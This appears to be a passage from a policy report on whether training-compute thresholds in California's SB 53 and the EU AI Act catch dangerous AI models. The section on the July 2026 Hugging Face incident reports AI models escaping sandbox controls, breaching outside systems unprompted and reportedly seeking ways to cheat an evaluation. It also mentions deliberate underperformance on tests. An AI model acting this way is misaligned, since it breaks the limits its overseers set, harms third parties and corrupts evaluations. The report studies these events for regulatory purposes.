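Specificity is the least useful of the three because it depends on how many small models one chooses to count. If the example included another 1,000 small, harmless models, specificity would rise to 99.4%, even though the threshold would work no better. Such models are plentiful. *Small models, big threats* (2026) uses test scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a single leaderboard.

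Lowering the threshold usually raises sensitivity and reduces precision. Suppose a lower threshold covers 12 more models, two of them dangerous. Sensitivity rises to 80%, while precision falls to 33% and specificity to 68%. Since 17% of the added models are dangerous, lowering the threshold is worthwhile if k/h, the cost of scrutinizing a model divided by the harm averted by scrutinizing a dangerous one, is below 17%.

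### Why sensitivity can look perfect

Nobody has this full table for real models. The laws require developers to test models above the threshold and mostly exempt the rest. In the example, a regulator would receive results for 12 models, six of them dangerous, and would have no record of any dangerous models below the threshold. Sensitivity would appear to be 6/6, or 100%. It would also appear to be 100% at any other threshold that covered at least one dangerous model.

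Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm cancer diagnoses mainly in patients whose screening test was positive, so the calculation leaves out cancers the test missed. The bias does not affect precision, because precision depends only on models that someone has tested.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasts compute thresholds with the weight below which doctors treat a newborn as at risk. The comparison is fair, although Cohere is an AI developer with an interest in lighter regulation. Hospitals weigh every baby and can find out what happened to both the heavy and the light ones, so researchers can check whether the cutoff is in the right place. AI regulators have no comparable records for models below their thresholds.

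Research data have a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents an index that combines nearly 40 tests into one score. In a discussion of it, Epoch says it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier". It also has little compute data for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Small models are therefore often missing because nobody has scored them, and large ones because only their developers know how much compute they used.

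### Testing a sample below the threshold

A regulator can correct the bias by testing a random sample of the models below the threshold. Suppose it tests 12 of the 48 and finds one dangerous model. The sample is a quarter of the group, so the best estimate is that four models below the threshold are dangerous. Estimated sensitivity is then 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, which equals the true value.

A sample of 12 leaves a lot to chance. If four of the 48 models are dangerous, a random 12 will include none of them 30% of the time, and the regulator will again conclude that sensitivity is perfect. The sample will include two or more 26% of the time, and the regulator will then estimate at least eight missed models and a sensitivity of 43% or less. A regulator that finds exactly one can be 95% confident only that the threshold missed between 1 and 16 dangerous models, which puts sensitivity anywhere from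 27% to 86%. Testing 24 models and finding two would narrow the range to between 2 and 10 missed models, or a sensitivity of 38% to 75%.

Random sampling works much less well when the group is large. If four of 5,000 models were dangerous, a random sample of 12 would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. The regulator would have to test more than 2,600 models for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

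A first test that takes little work can make the search manageable. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues propose one for the European Commission. An evaluator would collect a model's scores on existing tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, then combine them into one number, with weights based on how the scores vary together across models. The authority would compare that number with a reference model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the method every six months and guarding against developers that make a model underperform on purpose.

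A regulator could use such a score to choose which models below the threshold to test thoroughly. It should also test a few low-scoring models at random, because otherwise the score would introduce the same verification bias as the compute threshold. To estimate the total number of dangerous models below the threshold, it has to weight each result by how many models it represents. If it tests every high-scoring model but only one in ten of the others, each dangerous model it finds in the second group counts as about ten.

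Evaluators already test some models for reasons other than compute. CAISI, the US government's testing body, chose a leading Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model's weights were public, so CAISI could download them and run the tests on its own servers without the developer's help. Closed models below the threshold are harder to sample, because a regulator needs either the developer's consent or legal power to demand access.

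### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below that level but cannot rule out that they reach it. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's total must be higher than 33. Epoch counts each large training run once and leaves out later variants.

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is less certain. Two models on the list have estimates above it, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI has since published figures above 10^26 for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, bringing the count to at least four. GPT-4.5 could be a fifth. The list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25, but Epoch AI has a higher estimate based on the chips and time used to train it. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for many leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini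 3.1 Pro.

Forecasts can partly fill the gap. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided this training compute among models of different sizes as in 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecast for the cumulative number of models, with the 90% range in brackets.

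| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

A month later, a separate forecast in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030.

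The two forecasts are not fully independent, since both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database. Kumar and Manning tested their method on the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell within the 90% range. This was an easy test because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. In a somewhat harder test, the method gave a total of 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI counted 24.

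The 2026 forecast for 10^26 FLOP may be too high because it assumes that developers still divide their compute as they did before reasoning models. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, which suggests that at least one leading company has not followed the trend.

These counts help a regulator plan its staffing, but they cannot show whether a threshold is at the right level. Covering 77 models is reasonable only if enough of them are dangerous. The database is also least complete below the threshold, where any missed dangerous models would be. Both forecasts rely on the models that Epoch AI classes as notable. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them met its criteria for notability.

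### How much capability varies at equal compute

A compute threshold makes fewer errors when models trained with equal compute have similar abilities. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much abilities differ at equal compute, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many subjects, and separated the effect of compute from those of release period and developer.

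Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among 122 models from major developers. Another 32% to 47%, depending on the sample, came from differences between individual models that compute, release period and developer did not explain. Among major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. That factor is larger than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. For two models with the same training compute, it is roughly the difference between scoring 35% and 65% on the exam.

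Mertens and colleagues also report that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. These figures are higher than the others because they measure how much of the very best models' scores came from scale. A regulator needs to know how well compute separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the spread in performance among models with similar compute is the better guide to that.

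The 41-fold spread gives a rough idea of the errors to expect. Suppose the differences in efficiency follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a model is dangerous if it is at least as capable as the average model trained with 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP then has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 50% at 10^26 and 94% at 10^27. The probability of danger rises with compute almost as steeply as in the earlier example, where the slope was assumed.

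The next table applies this spread to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. It assumes that there are another 100 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and that models are spread evenly within each tenfold range. It leaves out models below 10^24 FLOP. The first column lists possible values for the compute at which an average model becomes dangerous, because nobody knows the true value.

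| Average model dangerous at | Sensitivity, threshold 10^25 | Precision, threshold 10^25 | Sensitivity, threshold 10^26 | Precision, threshold 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 73% | 83% | 27% | 99% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 95% | 41% | 57% | 78% |
| 10^27 FLOP | Nearly 100% | 10% | 89% | 28% |

If the average model becomes dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set there misses more than two in five dangerous models, because many models fall just below it and some of those are unusually efficient. A regulator that wants to catch nearly all dangerous models has to set the threshold well below that level and accept that a larger share of the models it catches won't be dangerous.

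Dangerous abilities may vary more than exam scores do. Mertens and colleagues found a 186-fold spread on a test of advanced school mathematics, rather than a 41-fold one. A 186-fold spread would lower the 57% in the middle row to about 45%.

### Small models that match large ones

Hooker uses pairs of models to make the same point. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% as many parameters. But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on so much text that it took roughly a fifth of Falcon's compute, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. All four models also used far less than 10^25 FLOP, so these examples cannot show that a legal threshold misclassified a model.

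More recent models fall on both sides of the thresholds. The table uses Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about eight points. Ranges like those in brackets are usually given at a 90% to 95% confidence level.

| Model | Released | Training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 (144.4–154.3) |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 (142.3–153.0) |
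| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 (135.3–148.0) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (146.4–157.6) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 (143.3–152.5) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 (145.1–154.6) |

Grok 4 and the Qwen model came out in the same month and scored nearly the same, although Grok 4 took about 100 times as much compute. Grok 4 is above both thresholds and the Qwen model is below both. Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year later, scored about the same as Grok 4. The Qwen model and gpt-oss-120b took almost the same compute but scored five points apart. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, so the gap in compute between Grok 4 and the Qwen model could be much smaller, but it is unlikely to disappear.

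Transformer anticipated this objection in 2024, accepting that small models sometimes beat larger ones but arguing that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 weakens that claim, since it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, and outsiders can't check the claim for many of 2026's leading models. A more limited version still fits the data. When Kimi K2.5 came out, GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 154.2 was six points higher than Kimi's. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP missed models that were close behind the leaders, but these figures don't show it missing the leaders.

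How much this matters depends on whether the models close behind are dangerous. General scores cannot settle that, but tests of hacking ability are more relevant. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, while earlier open models were six to ten months behind. CAISI found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but in ten software-exploitation tasks it never refused to build a working attack. Counting it as a missed model would also require knowing its training compute and deciding whether that level of ability is dangerous.

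### Specialised biological models

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences may be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot, because all its training goes towards one subject instead of also covering languages, history and programming. Such a model would mainly help someone with expert knowledge to design or alter a biological agent, whereas a chatbot might help a novice follow a laboratory procedure.

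The thresholds for general models would miss every dangerous biological model. Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP and found none. Lowering the thresholds would not help much in Europe or California, whose rules apply only to general-purpose models. The revoked Executive Order 14110 covered biological models through a separate threshold of 10^23 operations.

There is little evidence that 10^23 FLOP was a good level. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute in California released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 22 times the old biological threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data, and their tests found that the model performed poorly on such viruses. The threshold would have covered Evo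 2, perhaps needlessly on that evidence. However, anyone with the weights could train it further on the missing sequences with very little extra compute.

A biological model's capabilities therefore depend heavily on its training data, which a FLOP total does not describe. Such models are also difficult to evaluate. The general exams that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose are useless for a model that reads only DNA. The most convincing test of a harmful design would be to make it in a laboratory, but that would be dangerous, so evaluators rely on safer substitutes, such as testing how well the model predicts the effects of known mutations.

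Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend costly safety tests for models that either pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk uses. The second criterion could select a biological model however little compute it was trained with. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and expect other regulations to deal with part of the problem. If a regulator finds that most of the dangerous models its threshold misses are biological, it should add a rule for them rather than lower the threshold for all models.

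### Looking just below the threshold

Sensitivity describes the whole population of models, but a decision to lower a threshold slightly depends on the models just below it. The threshold is too high if more than a fraction k/h of those models are dangerous, and too low if less than that fraction of the models just above it are dangerous.

When a threshold triggers only inexpensive duties, counting dangerous models cannot show whether it is set at the right level. If a regulator tests 12 models just below the threshold and finds none dangerous, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 22% of such models are dangerous. To show with the same confidence that the share is below 1%, it would need to test 299 models and find them all harmless. That is several times the number of models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

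Evaluators can learn more from each model if they report how close it came to the capability threshold. Twelve models that fail at the first step of a ten-step attack are more reassuring than twelve that fail at the ninth, although both groups count as harmless. The regulator can also see whether models are getting closer over time.

The cost of testing harmless models is easier to measure. At $5 million per evaluation, testing the 12 covered models in the 60-model example costs $60 million, or $10 million for each dangerous model found. Testing the 12 models added by the lower threshold would cost another $60 million but find only two more dangerous models, at $30 million each. A regulator should record delays to useful products as well as the money spent. If the cost per dangerous model found rises for several years while developers find nothing that leads them to change their safeguards,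 the threshold is probably too low or the tests are poor.

Regulators should also record how long before any harm they first learned of a model's danger. Developers can give notice before training begins, except when a model crosses the threshold only through later updates. If warnings often arrive after release, lowering the threshold could help, but so could earlier testing. Longer notice helps only if someone acts on it. A similar problem in medicine is lead-time bias, where earlier diagnosis makes patients seem to survive longer even if they die on the same day they would have otherwise.

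### What incidents can reveal

Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm, and regulators could sort them by the compute of the model involved. Raw totals can mislead, because people use the largest models far more. Suppose models above a threshold cause eight incidents in 80 billion uses and models below it cause two in 4 billion. The larger models account for most of the incidents, but the smaller ones cause five times as many per use. A single case, such as the Hugging Face incident of 2026, can be a reason to review a threshold, but regulators can't calculate a rate from it. Attackers also have good reason to hide which model they used, which can make incidents harder to sort by compute.

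An absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety when the feared event is rare. If 24 models are in use for a year and none causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk per model could still be as high as 12% at the usual 95% confidence level. Some industries accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. No realistic number of years without a catastrophe would be enough to show that AI models meet such a standard.

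Surveys of ordinary harm have a related weakness. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 detected no rise in the share of American adults who had experienced cyber incidents since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. That is some evidence against a large, sudden wave of attacks on individuals. But if 10% of adults normally reported an incident, two polls of 1,000 people each would reliably detect a rise only if it reached about 14%. Such polls could also completely miss an attack on a power company or hospital.

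Finally, a year without incidents may mean that scrutiny worked. If the developers of all six dangerous models above the threshold in the example added effective safeguards, those models would cause no incidents. The regulator would also see no incidents if all 12 covered models had been harmless from the start.

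## California's 10^26 threshold and the incidents of 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In July, AI agents broke into another company's systems, and the law did not require anyone to report it. An Anthropic co-founder has since blamed the lack of a reporting requirement on the law's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The incident is evidence that the threshold is too high, but only if the threshold is why the law did not apply.

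### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to reveal their full abilities. According to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, adds that two models were involved and that they were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation.

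OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that none of the incidents triggered California's law.

Barry (2026) points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, an article for Epoch AI, that expert assessments and hacking tests had already led Epoch AI to expect frontier models to be capable of such an attack. The incident is good evidence that the two models had a dangerous capability, at least with reduced safeguards, but it does not show how much compute they took to train. Large AI companies usually keep that figure secret, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether the two models are above or below 10^26 FLOP.

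### Why the law did not require a report

The state said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. It is easy to take this phrase to mean the compute threshold. But SB 53 requires a report only if two conditions hold. The model must be a frontier model, which means more than 10^26 FLOP, and the event must be a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

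- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

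The first three require an injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in that exposes a company's data is neither. Property damage counts only as part of a catastrophe, and the law's threshold for that damage is more than $1 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of the duty as covering "injuries or damages" is therefore broader than the law's text.

The fourth kind comes closest, though a lawyer could argue either side of whether it applies. The models did subvert OpenAI's controls, but it is debatable whether they deceived the company or simply broke out. They were also in an evaluation at the time, although OpenAI had designed it to bring out hacking rather than deception.

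Official documents suggest that the obstacle is the definition of an incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, gave the Government Operations Agency two months to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. One was to update the definition of critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control incidents, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". The order does not mention changing the compute threshold.

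The order's wording also suggests that the governor's office considered the companies covered by the law, because SB 53 reserves the term "large frontier developer" for companies that meet both the compute and the revenue tests. The two models still may not have been covered, since a developer has to report only incidents that involve its frontier models. A company could have one model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and not have to report incidents involving another at 8 × 10^25.

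Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold, plus a cost test, but defined an incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack, it would be because of this broader definition, since its compute threshold was no lower.

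OpenAI's request to California also left the compute threshold unchanged. In August, the company asked the state to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct such as bypassing another company's security and compromising its confidential information. If the two models had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, this amendment would not have covered the incident that prompted it. This suggests that the models were above the threshold, but only weakly, because OpenAI may not have had the compute definition in mind when it drafted the request.

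The table shows what each change to the law would have achieved, assuming the state is right that the event did not qualify under the current definition.

| Version of the law | If the models took more than 10^26 FLOP | If they took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Present law | No report | No report |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25, same definition | No report | No report |
| Wider definition, threshold still 10^26 | Report | No report |
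| Wider definition and threshold of 10^25 | Report | Report |

Lowering the threshold alone would have made no difference in either case, because the definition was an obstacle regardless of the models' compute. It is unclear whether the threshold was also an obstacle.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish instead attributes the gap to reliance on the 10^26 threshold, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. His claim could be true only if OpenAI's two models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and he said in the same statement that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. Even if both models were below the threshold, his claim would be incomplete, because the definition would still have excluded the event.

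Europe handled the same incident differently. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable there, although similar ones in future may not be. The AI Act has a lower threshold than SB 53, at 10^25 FLOP, and also defines serious incidents more broadly, for example by including serious harm to property without a billion-dollar minimum. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the threshold or the definition made the difference.

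### The state's review and the Carnegie report

The Government Operations Agency's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. Under them, the state would expand incident reporting, set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design its successors.

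The summary gives no new compute figure, but it proposes that "all AI companies" follow the baseline standards. Read literally, this would remove the compute threshold for those standards, so a start-up that trained a small model to sort invoices would have to follow them too. The state may intend something narrower, because the summary elsewhere refers to oversight of "powerful AI models". On 2 December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom planned another executive order to let agencies start preparing for new AI laws before they pass.

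Earlier drafts of SB 53 relied less on the compute threshold. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below it among the changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The legislature had therefore considered covering smaller models and excluded them as a concession. The analysis does not attribute the change to a finding that smaller models were safe.

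The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026), an assessment of SB 53, on 10 November. The report describes the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to help by making companies disclose evidence about risk. The report recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years.

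The law was meant to generate evidence, and by that standard it performed poorly in July. The most informative incident of its first year became public because OpenAI chose to disclose it. GovAI similarly notes that recent incidents came to light through independent research, government evaluators, and disclosures by AI developers and by the companies their agents had breached.

The public cannot yet use incident reports filed under SB 53 to judge the threshold. SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries are due only from January 2027. The summaries will combine and anonymise the reports, so they will not help either unless the state also groups incidents by training compute.

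### Anthropic's disclosure

McCandlish's statement of 4 December is more relevant to the level of the threshold than the Hugging Face incident. He said most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had pushed the frontier of AI capabilities. Some took considerably less. IT之家 reports that he thought outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute, and that he credited many recent gains to better algorithms.

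If he is right, California's threshold fails by the legislature's own standard. The legislature wanted to follow the "very most advanced" systems, and some models that met that description at release were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. This conclusion holds whether or not those models were dangerous.

Anthropic is in a good position to know these figures, and disclosing them may help its competitors. But the statement also advertises Anthropic's efficiency and supports a policy the company was already promoting, and outsiders cannot verify the figures.

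McCandlish also did not name the models or say how much training compute each used, which are the details a regulator would most want to know. "Most" could mean six models in ten or nine in ten, and "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^25 would cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 but not one trained with 2 × 10^25.

backslashN relays a clarification that Anthropic's compute totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is unclear whether they also include the compute a larger Claude model used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission would count if the data were private. It is also unclear how Anthropic counts a model built by further training an earlier one. SB 53 adds the new training to the old, so a figure that covered only the latest update would be too low.

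Outsiders have tried to work out which models McCandlish meant. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had previously guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 operations in its initial training. He now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below 10^26. He thinks McCandlish's statement is consistent with totals above 10^26 for the more powerful Fable and Mythos models, and probably for Opus 5.5.

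The number format is part of what makes training compute hard to estimate. Chips such as the H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an estimate based on chips and training time can be wrong by a factor of two if it assumes the wrong format. Nesov's revision shows how uncertain such estimates are, and his new guesses may be no better than the old one.

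Even so, they suggest a more favourable reading of the 10^26 threshold. If Fable and Mythos are above it and most Opus models are below, it still covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the next tier. Whether that is good enough depends on how dangerous the next tier is.

### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for models from large AI developers. That recommendation predates the Hugging Face incident, and the case for it does not depend on the incident.

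David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the lower figure on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that a threshold of 10^25 is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models and could bring in smaller firms and independent developers with less capable systems. He also argued that they would find the costs harder to bear than well-funded laboratories, which could give the laboratories a competitive advantage.

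The first part is correct for the largest known model, GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI estimates took 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, or 94 times the proposed threshold. But it is not correct for every frontier model. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish said that some frontier Claude models took less than ten times the proposed threshold. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, the leading OpenAI model of August 2025, took 6.6 times the threshold. The gap between the threshold and the largest training run shows how much compute the richest developers can afford, but a less expensive model may be nearly as capable.

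Whether a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would apply to smaller firms depends on the rest of the rule. Anthropic proposed it for large developers, a condition missing from EconoTimes's account of the objection. If legislators applied it only to developers that also exceed California's revenue figure of $500 million, a firm with $50 million in revenue would have no new duties, though it would still have the current lighter duties for any model above 10^26 FLOP. If legislators instead lowered the general definition of a frontier model in SB 53, the lighter duties would apply to any developer above 10^25 FLOP, including small ones. Sacks's concern would then be reasonable, because compute for a run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024.

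Two facts limit it even in that case. The EU AI Act already applies heavier duties from 10^25 FLOP regardless of revenue, so a developer that sells such a model in Europe has to do much of the work anyway. Some strong models from smaller companies, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, are below 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimates. Neither threshold would cover them, which spares their developers the duties but is a weakness if the aim is to catch capable models.

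Sacks is right that the same evaluation takes up a larger share of a smaller training budget. OpenAI's experience after the July incident suggests that safeguards can be expensive even for the largest companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes OpenAI as saying that its stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Darren Kimura, an executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, warned that competitors may not be able to absorb such costs as easily.

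Anthropic replies that the change would probably affect its own models more than those of most other developers. McCandlish reasons that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so more of its models are between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. His disclosure implies that the change would affect Anthropic's own models, provided that few of them are below 10^25. The comparison with other developers is harder to accept, because he concedes that Anthropic does not know their figures. OpenAI and Google also sell smaller versions of their leading models, and many of those could be in the same range.

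Anthropic also might not face the highest costs even if it had the most newly covered models, because it could pay less for each one than a company crossing the threshold for the first time. A company that already has a risk framework, a testing team and a reporting procedure can apply them to another model fairly cheaply, while a newcomer has to build them all.

Under the earlier formula, scrutiny is worth its cost when p(C) exceeds k/h, so the right threshold depends on the developer's costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that scrutiny averts $100 million in harm if a model is dangerous. An established developer spends $500,000 to bring one more model under its existing procedures, while a newcomer spends $5 million. Then k/h is 0.5% for the established developer and 5% for the newcomer, and the right thresholds on the example risk curve are about 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, respectively.

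With these numbers, Anthropic's figure is about right for large developers, but Sacks is right that it would be too low for a small firm that had to start from nothing. A rule with a lower threshold for large developers would meet most of his objection, but it would miss any small firm with a dangerous model between the two thresholds, so it trades some safety for lower costs.

### How far the evidence moves the case against 10^26

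A regulator could learn something about the threshold from a single incident if it knew the model's training compute. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that 50% or 10% of dangerous models are trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If it then learns that a model involved in an incident was below the threshold, the chance that the threshold misses half of all dangerous models rises from 50% to 83%, because that finding is five times as likely if the share is 50%. If the model was above the threshold, the chance falls to 36%. If the model's compute stays secret, the chance remains at 50% regardless of how alarming the incident was.

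Even these shifts are too large for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's two models probably shared much of their design and training, so they should count as little more than one observation. The incident also began in an internal hacking test at one of the largest AI companies. Smaller developers may run fewer such tests or disclose fewer of the results, in which case the incidents revealed by these tests would tend to involve the largest models and make a high threshold look better than it is.

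McCandlish's statement is stronger evidence because it covers a whole year of releases and directly addresses compute. Based on it, the 10^26 FLOP threshold probably misses some models at or near the frontier. Showing that it misses dangerous models requires matching a model's compute to its test results. Claude Opus 4.6 may be a dangerous model that the threshold misses. CAISI used it as a benchmark when assessing the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, which built working software attacks on request, and Nesov's guess puts Opus 4.6 below 10^26 FLOP. The threshold misses a dangerous model if that guess is right and that level of hacking ability is dangerous.

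None of this establishes that 10^25 is the right replacement. Anthropic's efficiency may be unusual, as McCandlish believes, in which case a threshold based on its models would cover many less capable models from other developers. This advantage may be temporary if competitors adopt similar methods. The statement also gives no lower limit for the training compute of a frontier Claude model, so it provides no basis for choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 3 × 10^25.

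Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing each model's total training compute, how it counted that compute, and the results of its dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI could do the same for the two models in the July incident. California could require both companies to do so, since disclosing training compute would be a small burden on developers and the state could require it before anyone agrees where the threshold belongs.

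## Why a fixed threshold stops tracking risk as algorithms improve

Developers can now produce a given ability with much less training compute than they needed a few years ago. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data. When McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. As long as this progress continues, increasingly capable models will fall under any fixed threshold.

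### How fast the right threshold falls

Suppose that methods become g times more efficient each year. An ability that needs C0 FLOP of training today will then need, after t years:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It will need 10^25 after about 2.1 years, which is ln(10)/ln(3). A dangerous ability that first appeared at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore be possible at the European threshold of 10^25 about two years later.

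A model's effective compute, which reflects the same drift, is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date, or C × g^t. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), a model trained two years from now with 10^25 FLOP will have an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so it should perform about as well as a model trained today with nine times as much compute.

If the earlier example curve is based on effective compute, the risk at a fixed threshold rises as algorithms improve. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous if it is trained today, 17% if trained in one year and 47% if trained in two. Over those two years, the right threshold falls from 2.9 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a duty that costs 1% of the harm it averts, and from 1.9 × 10^26 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for one that costs 10%.

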